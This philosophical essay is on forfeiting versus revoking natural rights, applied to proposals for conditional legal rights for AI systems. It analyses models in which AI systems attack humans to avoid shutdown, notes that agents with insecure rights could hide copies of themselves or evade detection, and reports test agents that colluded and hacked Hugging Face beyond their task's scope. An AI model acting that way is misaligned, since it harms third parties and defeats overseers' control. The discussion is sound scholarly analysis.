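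The third premise is more doubtful, since governments might get their authority in some other way. Blackstone thought that an original contract was implied in living together, though he didn't believe that people had ever met to make one and choose a governor. But he also thought that every state needs a supreme and uncontrolled authority. If governments have authority because people can't live in peace without them, the limits on what individuals can transfer don't obviously limit what governments may do.

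Blackstone doesn't need a transfer to limit governments, because he thinks any human law contrary to the law of nature is invalid. This is hard to reconcile with his claim, in the first edition of his *Commentaries*, that the power of Parliament is "absolute and without control". The most natural explanation is that he is describing a moral limit without a legal remedy. If Parliament ordered the death of an innocent man, it would exceed its moral power, but no English court could overrule it.

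The first premise is the most controversial, particularly the claim that a person has no arbitrary power over his own life. Locke based it on the law of nature, which he identified with the will of God, but many people today think that a competent adult may decide to end her life. Feinberg also finds something peculiar in Adams's idea of a gift that one can't decline, give away or return. Recipients are usually free to dispose of gifts, although people sometimes give things, such as a family ring, on condition that the recipient keeps them.

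Part of Locke's argument works even if people can give others unlimited power over their own lives. Suppose nine of the ten settlers on an island agree that a governor may kill anyone he likes, and the tenth refuses. The nine can't give the governor any power over her, because they never had it themselves. He therefore has no right to kill her, whether or not her right to life is inalienable.

If the other nine settlers can't surrender their right to life, their agreement gives the governor no more power over them than over the tenth. The governor might claim that the tenth settler consented tacitly by using the island's roads. She could dispute that, but if her right is inalienable she doesn't need to.

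In Locke's argument, a ruler has no power to withdraw rights, both because no person naturally has arbitrary power over another and because nobody can create such a power by consenting to it. Only the second reason is a claim about inalienability. It is easy to confuse a right that the holder can't give away with a right that a ruler can't take, probably because both support the same complaint against a king.

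### Whether Locke believed in inalienable rights

A. John Simmons argued in 1983 that we shouldn't attribute inalienable rights to Locke. Locke's wording in the chapter on slavery gives this reading some support, although the chapter seems at first to contradict it. Locke says there that a man *lacks* the power to kill himself and therefore can't give that power to someone else, not that he has a right he can't hand over. Being unable to transfer a power he lacks doesn't give him an inalienable right, just as being unable to sell a neighbour's car doesn't make it my inalienable possession.

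In Hohfeld's terms, a man has a claim that other people not kill him, and on Locke's view he has no power to release them by agreeing that they may kill him whenever they please. His claim is inalienable to that extent, even if Locke framed the point in terms of a power that nobody ever had. But Simmons's doubts are a good reason not to extend this to every right Locke discussed. Locke thought people could sell their goods and their labour, and his argument concerns only arbitrary power over a person.

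On this view, even the right to life is partly alienable. Locke thought that a sergeant may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, and that a general may have him hanged for deserting. Neither may take a penny of the soldier's money, because the army doesn't need it to protect the country. Locke therefore accepted an absolute power over life when it served a limited purpose.

In another respect, Locke's and Blackstone's conclusion is stricter than a ban on relinquishing the right to life. Locke held that someone who can't take his own life can't give another person power over it. Blackstone agreed that nobody may dispose of his own life on his own authority. Both statements seem to rule out a patient's revocable request for euthanasia as well as a permanent contract to kill. Both men apparently thought that the holder of the right to life can't even waive it.

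This weakens Feinberg's account of the American founders. He thinks they probably regarded the right to life as discretionary, since most of the natural rights in their writings protected people's choices. That is good evidence about the rights to speech and religion. But if Jefferson took his view of the right to life from Locke or Blackstone, he may have believed that people have a duty to stay alive.

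### Limiting a right and withdrawing it

Feinberg's main evidence that the founders didn't consider natural rights indefeasible is that they accepted legal limits on them. He writes that most eighteenth-century manifestos and constitutions state or imply that natural rights can legitimately be limited, and that the founders' letters and essays describe rights whose exercise governments may abridge or modify.

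This shows that the founders thought natural rights had limits, but not that they thought a government could withdraw them. To use Feinberg's example, someone can accept speed limits and still deny that the government may abolish freedom of movement.

The founders could also have thought that the limits were part of the rights from the start. James Wilson, who signed the Declaration and later lectured on law, took this view in *Of the Natural Rights of Individuals*. He defined natural liberty as acting on one's inclinations, provided that one does not injure others and that no public interest demands one's labour. On this definition, a law against assault takes away no natural liberty, because nobody ever had a liberty to assault people.

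Others thought that people did give up some natural rights when they entered society. The Tenth Amendment Center, an American advocacy group, quotes Samuel Adams as saying that people keep every natural right that they haven't expressly given up or "necessarily ceded" by forming a society. So Adams must have thought that people can renounce some natural rights, but not the *essential* ones. Blackstone similarly described people as giving up part of their natural liberty in exchange for living in society, and thought the exchange was worthwhile.

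Blackstone required each restriction on liberty to serve some public purpose. A law of Edward IV had forbidden gentlemen below the rank of lord to wear points longer than two inches on their shoes. Blackstone thought this oppressive because nobody benefited from it, however ridiculous the fashion was. He defended a law of Charles II that ordered people to bury the dead in wool, because it supported the wool trade. His judgement about particular laws may be open to doubt, but he wasn't giving Parliament a power to restrict liberty for any reason it liked.

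Blackstone also accepted measures that are harder to describe as mere limits. Parliament could force a landowner to sell land for a new road if it paid him in full. When the country was in real danger, it could also let the Crown imprison suspects for a short time without giving a reason. An innocent suspect imprisoned this way has done nothing to forfeit his liberty, so it is hard to see how this power fits Blackstone's claim that a legislature may abridge natural rights only when their holder has forfeited them.

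The landowner's case is easier because, as with the cabin owner in the blizzard, the public overrides his wishes and owes him compensation. The Crown might also be overriding the prisoner's right in an emergency, but Blackstone doesn't say that it owes him anything when the danger is over. Feinberg is therefore right that these rights weren't absolute in the founders' sources. But Blackstone treated imprisonment without a stated reason as an emergency exception that only Parliament could authorise, which is weak evidence for a general power to revoke liberty at will.

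### Forfeiting an inherent right

Locke's argument from lack of power applies to transferring rights, so it doesn't rule out forfeiting them. A murderer loses his right to life by killing someone else, not by transferring it, so he doesn't need power over his own life to forfeit that right.

Locke thought that a man who commits an act deserving death forfeits his life to the person he has wronged. That person may delay killing him and make him work instead, and "does him no injury by it". If the captive finds slavery worse than death, he can resist his master and get himself killed. This seems inconsistent with Locke's denial that a man has power over his own life, although Locke might say that the life is no longer the captive's to protect.

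If his master can't wrong him, the captive seems to have lost his standing towards the master and not just one right. But Locke says that the two can agree on limited power and limited obedience, and that slavery stops for as long as the agreement lasts. The captive must therefore still be able to make an agreement that binds his master, which someone without any moral status presumably couldn't do.

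Some people object that nobody can forfeit an inherent right. Feinberg doesn't make this argument, but his lecture contains the premises for it. He describes human rights as rights that people are said to have unconditionally, simply because they are human. Later he describes a forfeitable right as one that its holder must qualify for by behaving properly. If the right to life is unconditional, it can't also depend on good behaviour. Byas reaches a similar conclusion from the premise that criminals are still persons.

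This misinterprets the historical doctrine. Blackstone calls life "a right inherent by nature in every individual" and says a few pages later that people frequently forfeit it by committing capital crimes. He evidently meant that people have the right from birth without anyone granting it, not that they keep it whatever they do. Similarly, a baby can become a British citizen at birth without doing anything to deserve it, and a home secretary may still be able to take that citizenship away thirty years later.

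The objection is more serious as a view about what rights people really have. Locke and Blackstone relied on God's permission or the law of nature to explain how a murderer loses a right that he couldn't have given away. Someone who rejects those premises but keeps the idea of inherent rights has to find another explanation, or justify punishment without saying the criminal has lost the right. But disagreeing with the natural-rights writers can't show that their doctrine of inalienability ruled out forfeiture.

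### When the ruler decides who has forfeited a right

Suppose a king can't withdraw anyone's right to life but may execute people who have forfeited it. If he alone decides who has forfeited it, he can have a critic arrested, declare him a traitor and hang him. The king wrongs the critic, who hasn't forfeited his right, since a false accusation doesn't make him guilty. But the critic still dies, as he could under a king who claimed the power to kill at will.

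Locke argued that two people with no standing rule and no common judge to appeal to are still in a state of nature towards each other. An absolute monarch's subjects are in this position towards him. He thought they were worse off than people without any government, who can at least judge for themselves whether someone has wronged them and defend themselves. He considered it much more dangerous to be at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others than of 100,000 separate individuals.

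He therefore required rulers to govern by published, standing laws and to let known, authorised judges decide disputes. The king can still accuse an innocent critic, but to punish him, the king must cite a law that existed before the critic spoke and persuade a judge that the critic broke it.

Blackstone held that a standing law must apply generally. If a legislature passes an act to confiscate the goods of one man, Titius, it has passed a sentence and not a law, because the act applies to nobody else. An act defining treason for everyone is a law, even if Titius is the first person charged under it. Blackstone also considered it cruel and unjust to punish people for things that were legal when they did them. The emperor Caligula reportedly had his laws written in very small letters and hung on high pillars to trap people, so the laws were technically published but hard to read.

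These requirements don't stop a legislature from defining crimes too broadly. If criticising the king has been a capital offence for a century, an honest judge may have to convict the critic. Blackstone thought laws imposing death for trivial causes were also tyrannical, though less so than a power to kill at pleasure, because people at least know what the law forbids. That is true, but a man who can stay alive only by never criticising the king isn't very free.

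Locke's further answer is that a legislature's laws must conform to the law of nature and serve the public good. A law that makes criticism a capital crime exceeds the legislature's power, so breaking it doesn't forfeit anyone's life. He also preferred assemblies whose members return to ordinary life when the assembly dissolves, since they then have to live under the laws they made. Both points help, but an ordinary judge may have no authority to overrule a legislature that ignores the law of nature.

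Locke also applied forfeiture to rulers, as a last resort. Blackstone quotes him as saying that legislators who abuse their trust forfeit it, and that their power returns to the people. Blackstone wouldn't adopt this conclusion, however just it might be in theory, because it would dissolve the government and repeal every law at once. He also thought that letting each individual decide when to resist would lead to anarchy. The problem of who judges forfeiture therefore applies to claims against rulers as well as claims against the people.

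Blackstone says, for example, that after James II had attacked the constitution, a convention declared that he had abdicated and that the throne was vacant. But James didn't mean to give up the crown, and he later took an army to Ireland to try to regain it. By the usual definitions, he forfeited his crown or had it withdrawn. By calling this an abdication, the convention avoided claiming a power to judge a king.

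### How much of the thesis survives

The natural-rights writers were more explicit about denying people the power to surrender inalienable rights than about anything else. Anyone who cites their doctrine to defend selling oneself into slavery misreads it, because the doctrine forbids such a sale. Locke and Blackstone seem to have ruled out even a revocable waiver of the right to life.

The thesis is right that the doctrine doesn't rule out forfeiture, and partly right about third parties. Locke's argument denies rulers the power to withdraw natural rights at will but not the power to punish, because he thought people in a state of nature could already punish wrongdoers and had handed this power to society. A ruler may therefore take away a murderer's liberty under a standing law, provided the ruler isn't the only judge of the murderer's guilt.

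None of this protects rights that a legislature has created. Blackstone's example is the old English rule that a wife's goods became her husband's when they married, which he said had no foundation in nature. A husband who lost that right when Parliament changed the law couldn't claim that Parliament lacked the power to withdraw it, since only the law had given it to him. Likewise, the state's power to revoke a driving licence doesn't depend on drivers having surrendered anything, so Locke's argument gives them no immunity, although they may have other good reasons to object if an official can revoke their licences on a whim.

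## How proposals for conditional AI rights take rights away

AI systems are currently property, like other software, and their owners may switch them off or delete them. If a legislature gave AI systems legal rights, it could set conditions on them, as it does for driving licences. Several people have proposed such rights, usually on condition that the system behaves well. Under these schemes, a system that misbehaves would lose its rights, which resembles forfeiture. But most of the proposals would also let someone withdraw rights from a system that has done nothing wrong, or at least don't rule this out.

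### Why give AI systems rights at all

The most detailed case comes from *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher. It concerns future AI systems that can carry out long plans and whose goals differ from their owners'. An owner has good reason to shut down or reprogram such a system. The system can foresee this, so it has reason to attack first.

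They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI system alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI system attacks | 1,000 each | AI system 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI system leaves humans alone | AI system 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Threatening to punish the AI system doesn't help, because a system that already expects humans to destroy it has nothing more to lose.

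Salib and Goldstein first consider a right against needless shutdown, deletion or reprogramming, which would still let owners make the system work full-time on human goals. Suppose that under this right an obedient system gets 1,500 and the humans who exploit it get 3,500. The system then does better by obeying than by fighting for 1,000, and the humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone for 3,000. But if a successful attack is worth only 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is too little to share for humans to give the system the 1,000 it could get by fighting and still keep the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The right also only makes the humans who respect it worse off, so AI systems would have reason to expect them to withdraw it later.

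The two authors therefore prefer rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. An AI system could then design a vaccine in return for computing power. Both sides gain from the exchange, so humans have a selfish reason to keep respecting the rights. In the model, each exchange earns each side 3, and after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. The rights also give the AI system something a court can take away.

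Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, starts from the problem that it can be hard to hold anyone responsible when an AI system makes a harmful decision that no human chose. He would let the system run a limited company, which could own assets and make contracts, under a second company that a human controls. If the first company caused damage, the victim would at least know whom to sue. A pilot using a company in Cyprus is under development.

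### Three meanings of "qualified"

An informal proposal would give AI agents, meaning AI systems that act for long periods without supervision, "qualified" rights, which the grantor would give conditionally and could take away. Agents would feel secure enough to cooperate with people but would have too much to lose to risk serious misconduct. The proposal compares these rights to freedom of speech, which a state may restrict for the sake of national security. In its example, an agent that holds patents on its own inventions considers hacking a rival firm for useful data. If the state catches the agent, it can revoke the agent's right to hold patents and seize its whole portfolio and the profits.

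A ban on printing troop movements limits a newspaper's freedom of speech but doesn't remove it, since the newspaper can still criticize the government in tomorrow's editorial. The agent that hacks its rival, by contrast, loses its right because of what it did, which is much closer to forfeiture.

"Can be taken away" also covers a third possibility, revocation without fault. For example, a government worried about how many patents AI agents own might cancel all of them, including those of agents that have never broken a law. A state could cite national security for any of the three, whether it keeps one invention secret, punishes an agent that spies, or cancels every AI-held patent when a war starts.

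The proposal requires the circumstances to be clear and fixed in advance. This protects agents from a minister's arbitrary decisions, but it doesn't guarantee that only wrongdoers lose their rights, because "in a national emergency" can also be a clear condition. The proposal also treats "qualified" as a synonym for "derogable", which human-rights lawyers usually reserve for rights that a state may suspend in a public emergency. Such a suspension typically affects everyone, whether or not they have done anything wrong.

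The patent example also conflates losing existing patents with losing the right to hold any. An agent whose portfolio the state seizes could still patent new inventions if it kept that right, much as Feinberg's man who gives everything away can still own property later. Seizure resembles a very large fine, while loss of the right resembles permanent disqualification, so a grantor who could impose only one of them would have much less power.

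Salib and Goldstein distinguish limits on rights from losses of rights more clearly. They argue against giving AI systems rights to improve themselves, to reproduce, or to have comprehensive privacy. Software is so easy to copy that AI systems with a right to reproduce could soon far outnumber people, and a system with full privacy could secretly develop dangerous abilities. An AI system barred from copying itself under this scheme hasn't lost a right, because it never had the right to reproduce.

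### Wrongs and broken rules

Four questions help distinguish forfeiture from revocation: what the holder must have done, whether the loss needs someone's decision, who judges the facts, and whether the grantor could withdraw the right anyway. The answer to the first is clearest in the patent example, because an agent that steals data wrongs the firm it steals from.

Salib and Goldstein would penalise a wider range of conduct. They suggest the law could recognise an AI system's contracts, property and lawsuits only if the system doesn't use its wealth to become more able to harm humans. The system might have a duty not to improve its own abilities without human oversight, and not to buy weapons or political influence. It might also have to log what it uses computing power for and give regulators copies of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

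One proposed duty would forbid AI systems from getting better at certain tasks that humans still do best, so that the systems keep needing human workers. A system that secretly learned to maintain its own servers would break this rule, though the only person it might harm is the technician it replaced.

The penalties wouldn't depend on harm either. Salib and Goldstein think that breaking such a rule will often do no immediate harm, so they would measure the penalty by how much the breach helped the system to become powerful enough to escape control. They accept that the penalties could look severe by human standards. On a theory like Goldman's, a system that has harmed nobody forfeits very little, so forfeiture couldn't justify such penalties. They are better understood as withdrawal for cause, based partly on a prediction about what the system could do later, as it was when the home secretary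 took away Shamima Begum's citizenship.

The two authors defend these harsh penalties by pointing out that they are less of a burden on very competent actors, who can easily comply. That is plausible for a rule against buying weapons, but less so for a rule against getting better at something, because a system might improve at one task as a side effect of practising another. The authors also warn that if penalties are too harsh, AI systems won't be able to trade productively at all.

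Brensing's proposal is even further from forfeiture, because an AI system could lose its position running a company without having broken any rule. He lists "exit triggers" that suspend the system's control of the company or lead to an investigation. Some involve misconduct, such as breaking the criminal law or repeatedly ignoring the company's stated purposes, but others need not. A security breach that exposes customers' data suspends the system's control at once, even if an outside hacker caused it. The system can also face investigation, and possibly suspension, because the law has changed or because the company persistently earns too little, which can happen to an honest business.

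### Who decides, and who can check the decision

In Brensing's structure, the holding company owns and directs the company that the AI system runs, and can veto the system's decisions or shut it down. If the arrangement ends, the holding company takes direct control, discloses the company's finances and decisions, distributes the remaining assets for its stated purposes, and publishes its reasons.

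This procedure is fairly orderly, but it doesn't make the AI system's position secure. Although independent auditors would review the company every year, Brensing doesn't let an outside body make the final decision on whether a trigger has occurred. He also doesn't limit the veto and the shutdown power to cases where one has. He recognises arbitrary shutdown as a risk and relies on bad publicity, legal exposure and public reporting to discourage it. On Pettit's account, these deterrents would reduce the holding company's domination of the system by making interference harder, but the system would still run the company only as long as someone else allowed it to.

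The AI system has no rights that could be taken away. The company owns the assets and makes the contracts, so a supplier who fails to deliver wrongs the company. If the holding company shuts the system down, the company loses the software that ran it, but the system has no legal claim. Brensing intends this, calling the arrangement "conditional, monitored, and revocable" and contrasting it with moral status, which people don't usually think anyone can revoke. He leaves open whether AI systems have moral status, so dissolving the company wouldn't settle whether anyone owes the system anything.

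Another informal proposal would protect the AI system itself. People would hire AI systems rather than own them. A system could turn down work, and either side could end a job at any time. The developer would shape the system's initial values but then lose the power to edit it, and an independent oversight body would keep its weights. The system could move between hosting companies, and nobody could delete it or halt its main copy without due process. A system that found no work would still keep running.

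Under this proposal, losing a job is fairly harmless, because the system keeps its memories and its life outside work. Its protection against deletion is closer to an immunity than anything in the other proposals. But the proposal doesn't specify what due process would have to establish before a system could be deleted. The system would be much more secure if a tribunal had to find that it had committed a serious crime than if the tribunal only had to find that it had become dangerous or outdated. The proposal also acknowledges that it leaves open who would keep the oversight body honest.

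Salib and Goldstein think that AI systems would also need a right to due process, at least in disputes about contracts, property and injuries. This would help a system whose customer refuses to pay, but it wouldn't help much against a legislature that changes the law. They consider the worry that a government might tax AI systems so heavily that their property becomes worthless, and that the systems couldn't prevent this without a vote. They reply that foreign companies and non-citizens often can't vote either, yet few governments tax them that heavily, because a country would lose the benefits of trading with them.

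A larger gap is that the proposed rights would probably not protect AI systems if they did something terrible, such as trying and failing to overthrow humanity. Some people fear that AI rights would be impossible to undo. Proponents reply that humans would probably unite against sharing the world with AI systems after such an event, and that the rights "would not likely stand in the way". They add that overriding the rights for human safety has lower moral stakes, since human safety was the reason for granting them.

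Revoking AI rights after an attack would presumably also end the rights of AI systems that had nothing to do with it. An agent that had spent ten years selling vaccine designs could lose its rights because a different agent, made by a different company, tried to seize power. Salib and Goldstein want penalties that fit the violation in ordinary cases, but they seem to accept revocation without fault in an emergency. This makes humans more likely to accept their scheme, but it also makes the scheme harder for AI systems to rely on. They could answer that humans would revoke these rights only after a catastrophe and would lose a great deal of trade by doing so. That may be enough reassurance, but AI systems would still have to trust people's judgement when people are most frightened.

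### Getting a right back

Allen, the defendant who kept interrupting his own trial, could return to the courtroom as soon as he was willing to behave. The proposals contain much less detail about how an AI system could regain what it had lost. The proposal for qualified rights doesn't address this. Brensing uses the word "suspension", which suggests that the loss might be temporary, but he sets out no procedure for restoring the system's control. Salib and Goldstein compare an AI system barred from certain transactions to a crooked lawyer who has lost his licence, but they don't explain how the system could requalify. They do want small penalties for small violations, so a system that made a minor mistake would keep most of its rights.

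Whether an AI can regain lost rights matters for safety as well as fairness. An agent that has permanently lost all its rights has no more reason to obey the law than one that never had rights, and Salib and Goldstein themselves argue that a system with nothing to lose can't be deterred. If the agent could recover its rights after, say, five years of good conduct, it would still have something to gain by obeying the law.

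Anthropic, an AI company, describes the opposite process, from less freedom to more. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the company wants its AI model Claude to have. It doesn't grant legal rights. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company uses the constitution to train Claude, which may not always live up to it.

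If Claude finds evidence during a task that the business using it is committing massive fraud, Anthropic wants it, for now, to prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over drastic action. Claude may not know the whole story, often can't check it, and could be the target of a trick. It could also make the same mistake in many conversations at once. Anthropic expects to extend Claude's autonomy "as infrastructure and research let us trust Claude" to act on its own judgement in more situations.

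Under this scheme, Claude's autonomy depends on whether people can reasonably trust it. Its conduct is only part of the evidence for that, so the scheme is not quite conduct-conditioned. Claude could behave perfectly for years and still get no more autonomy if researchers had no good way to check its judgement. Better tools for sharing context and verifying claims could also justify more autonomy without any change in how Claude behaves.

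In that passage, Anthropic explains what would lead it to extend Claude's autonomy but not what would lead it to reduce that autonomy again. It also states that its official decision-making processes have the final say when the people directing Claude disagree about safety. So Claude's extra freedom would probably be a liberty that Anthropic could withdraw at its discretion, not a claim against Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is much too early to make the document hard to amend. That seems right while nobody knows how far to trust these systems, but keeping the document easy to amend also means that a later version could take away what an earlier one gave.

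Anthropic's authority over Claude is also limited. If someone steals Claude's weights, or a group inside the company bypasses its official processes, Claude no longer has to support their efforts to oversee and correct it. A thief who announces that he is reducing Claude's autonomy has about as much authority to do so as a neighbour who tells a woman she must stay indoors.

### The proposals compared

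| | Qualified rights | Salib and Goldstein | Brensing | AI systems for hire | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the AI system has | Legal rights, such as holding patents | Rights to contract, own property and sue | Control of a company that holds the rights | Freedom to refuse work, and protection against deletion | Some freedom to use its own judgement |
| Who can take it away | The state | Courts and regulators, or humanity in an emergency | The holding company | Either side can end a job; for deletion, unspecified | Anthropic |
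| Wrong or broken rule? | A wrong, in the patent example | A broken rule is enough | Neither is necessary | Neither for a job; for deletion, unspecified | Unspecified |
| Does the loss need a decision? | Yes | Yes | Some triggers suspend control at once | Yes | Yes |
| Who judges the facts? | Unspecified | Courts, at least in private disputes | Unspecified, though auditors review the company | Nobody for a job; for deletion, an undefined due process | Anthropic |
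| Withdrawal without fault? | Unclear | Yes, in an emergency | Yes | Yes for a job; for deletion, unspecified | Apparently possible |
| Is there a way back? | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | It can look for another job | Anthropic expects autonomy to grow |

The patent example comes closest to forfeiture, but it says the state "can" strip the agent of its right, so the agent has probably forfeited only its immunity to having the right taken away. In Brensing's structure, the system may have no such immunity to forfeit, since the holding company can shut it down anyway.

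### What the threat of losing a right can deter

The threat of losing a right deters an AI agent less if the agent may well lose the right anyway. A right that the grantor can withdraw for any reason may therefore not give the grantor the strongest hold over the agent. A simple calculation using the patent example shows how deterrence weakens. The model and numbers are illustrative and don't come from any of the proposals.

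Suppose an agent holds patents worth V and could gain G by hacking a rival. It keeps G even if the state catches it. The state detects the hacking and takes all the agent's patents with probability p. The state may also withdraw the patents for reasons unrelated to the agent's conduct, with independent probability r.

If the agent complies, it can expect to keep (1 − r)V. If it hacks, it gains G but keeps its patents only if it escapes both kinds of loss, so it can expect G + (1 − p)(1 − r)V. Compliance therefore pays only if:

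p(1 − r)V > G

The left-hand side is the expected cost of hacking, counting only patents that the agent would otherwise have kept. In this example, V is 100, G is 20 and p is 0.3.

| Chance of withdrawal without fault (r) | Expected value if the agent complies | Expected value if it hacks | Expected cost of hacking, against a gain of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 76 | 24 |
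| 0.5 | 50 | 55 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 34 | 6 |

If the state takes patents only from wrongdoers, the agent risks an expected loss of 30 to gain 20 by hacking, so it does better to comply. If the agent has an even chance of losing its patents whatever it does, hacking adds an expected loss of only 15, so it does better to hack. Hacking becomes the better choice once r, the chance of losing the patents regardless of conduct, rises above one third.

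The state could respond by catching more hackers. It would have to catch more than 40 per cent of them when r is 0.5, but when r is 0.8 even catching all of them wouldn't be enough, because the patents an honest agent can expect to keep are worth no more than the stolen data.

A forfeitable right can give its holder a reason to behave well, but each additional way of losing it without fault weakens that reason. In the extreme case, r is 1 and the threat of forfeiture gives the holder no reason to behave well. Salib and Goldstein describe this situation under current law, in which an AI system expects its owner to shut it down or reprogram it whatever it does.

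The agent's estimate of how likely withdrawal is matters here, not whether anyone has the power to withdraw. A government that has long left honest agents alone might keep r close to zero even if its law lets it cancel any patent. But the agent would have to rely on the next government doing the same. An immunity against withdrawal without fault gives the agent a better reason for confidence, as long as courts enforce it.

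Salib and Goldstein's model of repeated trade has the same problem. It leaves out discounting, which means giving later gains less weight. They say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed for peace to be the better choice, but no number is enough if the AI system's rights are too insecure. Suppose that after each exchange there is a fixed chance that humans will end those rights. If each exchange is worth 3, the system's expected total is 3 divided by that chance. With a chance of 1 in 1,000, it can expect only 3,000, however long trade could continue, which is less than the 5,000 a successful attack is worth. Trading is better for the system than attacking only if the chance is below 6 in 10,000. These payoffs are arbitrary, so the exact threshold means little, but other payoffs would also give a threshold.

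### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that withdrawal without fault is independent of how the agent behaves. In practice, a government that can withdraw patents at will might do so mostly against agents it suspects but can't convict. The power would then work like extra detection and could strengthen the deterrent. An employer who can fire anyone, but fires only thieves, gives her workers a good reason not to steal. This is the best argument for discretion, but it depends on the suspicions being fairly accurate.

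The calculation also assumes that the state never punishes an innocent agent by mistake. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it wrongly convicts an agent that complied, and r is 0. Complying is then worth 90, the same as hacking, so the agent no longer has any reason to comply. Independent review protects honest agents and also keeps the threat effective, by making punishment depend on whether an agent complied.

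If the state can recover the stolen data or its value, hacking becomes less attractive. With r at 0.5, the agent gains 20 only in the 70 per cent of cases where it escapes detection, an average of 14. That is slightly less than the expected cost of 15, so complying is again the better choice. The patent proposal calls for seizing profits tied to the agent's inventions, which might include its earnings from the stolen data. But data is hard to recover once an agent has learned from it.

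Agents also differ in how much they have to lose. An agent with patents worth 10 risks only 3 by hacking, even if the state never withdraws patents without fault. So the threat of losing patents works best on rich, established agents and hardly at all on new ones. And if any crime forfeits an agent's entire portfolio, the threat gives it no reason to stop after stealing one file. Salib and Goldstein's graduated penalties avoid this problem, because an agent that has committed a small violation still has something to lose.

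A more dangerous omission is that the gain from wrongdoing may depend on r. An agent that expects to lose its rights anyway has a reason to commit wrongs that would prevent the loss, such as hiding copies of itself or disabling the office that keeps the patent register. Insecure rights give such an agent less to lose from misconduct and more to gain from it. A very capable agent might also lower p by hiding what it does.

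Finally, the calculation assumes that the agent weighs gains against losses and values its patents. An agent with no interest in money wouldn't care about losing them. An agent could also respond to the threat exactly as predicted without being capable of fault. A law that took away such an agent's rights might control its behaviour without punishing it for anything.

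## Whether an AI system could waive or forfeit a right

A rat that gets a shock whenever it presses a lever will soon stop pressing it, but it did nothing wrong by pressing it. Similarly, an AI agent might avoid hacking because it would lose its patents, even if it were incapable of fault. If such an agent hacked someone anyway and the state took its patents, the state would be withdrawing those rights for cause, but the agent would not have forfeited them.

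An AI system can forfeit a right only if it had the right before it did wrong and is capable of fault. It usually also needs notice of the rule and a fair chance to comply. The system that loses the right must be the same one that did the wrong. Adult humans usually meet these conditions, but it is much less clear that an AI system does, especially if a company can run thousands of copies of it at once.

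### Having a right to lose

Sussman (2023), in *A Behavioral Theory of Robot Rights*, distinguishes having fundamental legal rights from being eligible for them. A society's laws and institutions determine whether a robot has these rights, but a robot's eligibility is a moral question about what it is like. A robot could therefore be eligible for rights that no legislature has given it.

Such a robot has never had legal rights, so it couldn't forfeit them by attacking someone, even if people said it had. If the legislature then refused to grant the robot any, that would be withholding rights rather than taking them away. Sussman thinks that society should grant rights to every eligible entity, whatever its other properties. On that view, a bad record doesn't seem to justify refusing to grant an eligible robot any rights, although the robot might forfeit some after receiving them.

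### Being capable of fault

Sussman rejects the common view that only moral agents, those whom others can appropriately praise or blame, are eligible for rights. Infants have rights even though nobody blames them. A defender of the view could widen the criterion to include anyone who will be, once was or could have been a moral agent, but would still have to explain what makes someone a moral agent.

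Sussman considers two common explanations of what makes something a moral agent and finds problems with both. One is that moral agents act voluntarily. Patrick Hew uses this standard to argue that machines aren't moral agents, because a human programmer wrote the highest-level rule that governs everything a machine does, including any changes it makes to its own program. But if earlier causes determine human choices too, perhaps nobody meets the standard. The other explanation is that moral agents have consciousness or intentions, but we can't directly observe these in anyone but ourselves.

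Sussman would instead grant fundamental rights to any android, or humanlike robot, that is behaviourally indistinguishable from at least one human. This might be a good test for having rights, but it can't replace moral agency as a condition for forfeiting them. An android that behaved exactly like a toddler would pass, but we couldn't blame it any more than we could blame a toddler. An android that behaved exactly like a competent adult would be harder to excuse, because the same reasoning from similar behaviour suggests blaming it whenever we would blame the adult.

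In *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, Su and Teo (2026) separate rights from moral personhood and from associated qualities such as sentience and consciousness. They consider, for example, whether rights could help fit AI agents into existing rules on responsibility and liability, or counterbalance the power of the companies that control them. Limited companies also have legal rights for practical reasons. But if a system can get rights without being a person, we can't infer from its rights whether it can be at fault. A court might have good reason to withdraw these rights when the system breaks a rule, but that wouldn't make the withdrawal a forfeiture.

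Some philosophers think that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine what they do. On a common version of this view, responsibility depends on whether someone can recognise a reason against an act and change her behaviour because of it. We could apply this test to AI systems without first settling whether they are conscious, although many people will think that blaming something unconscious makes no sense.

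### Notice and a fair chance to comply

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents did and why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack.

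No AI agent had legal rights, so none could forfeit any. But suppose each agent had a right to keep running.

The agents had notice of at least one relevant rule. Under their instructions, they had to complete each task in one intended way and would fail if they used another. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One judged the activity malicious and did not take part. Another decided for ethical reasons not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept taking part in other ways.

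These agents seem to have recognised reasons against an act and, occasionally, to have acted on them. The two that held back changed what they did, which is at least some evidence against the objection that the agents had only learned to produce the kind of sentences that people write about ethics.

The notice was less clear than it looks, because the agents also received requests and assignments from one another and may have taken these as instructions. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Similarly, we would probably blame a new employee less for ignoring a safety manual he has read if all his colleagues ignore it too.

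Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. The test's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40 per cent of its targets. But an impossible task is a weak excuse for attacking a company. The agents could have obeyed the rules and failed, just as a student can leave an unanswerable exam question blank.

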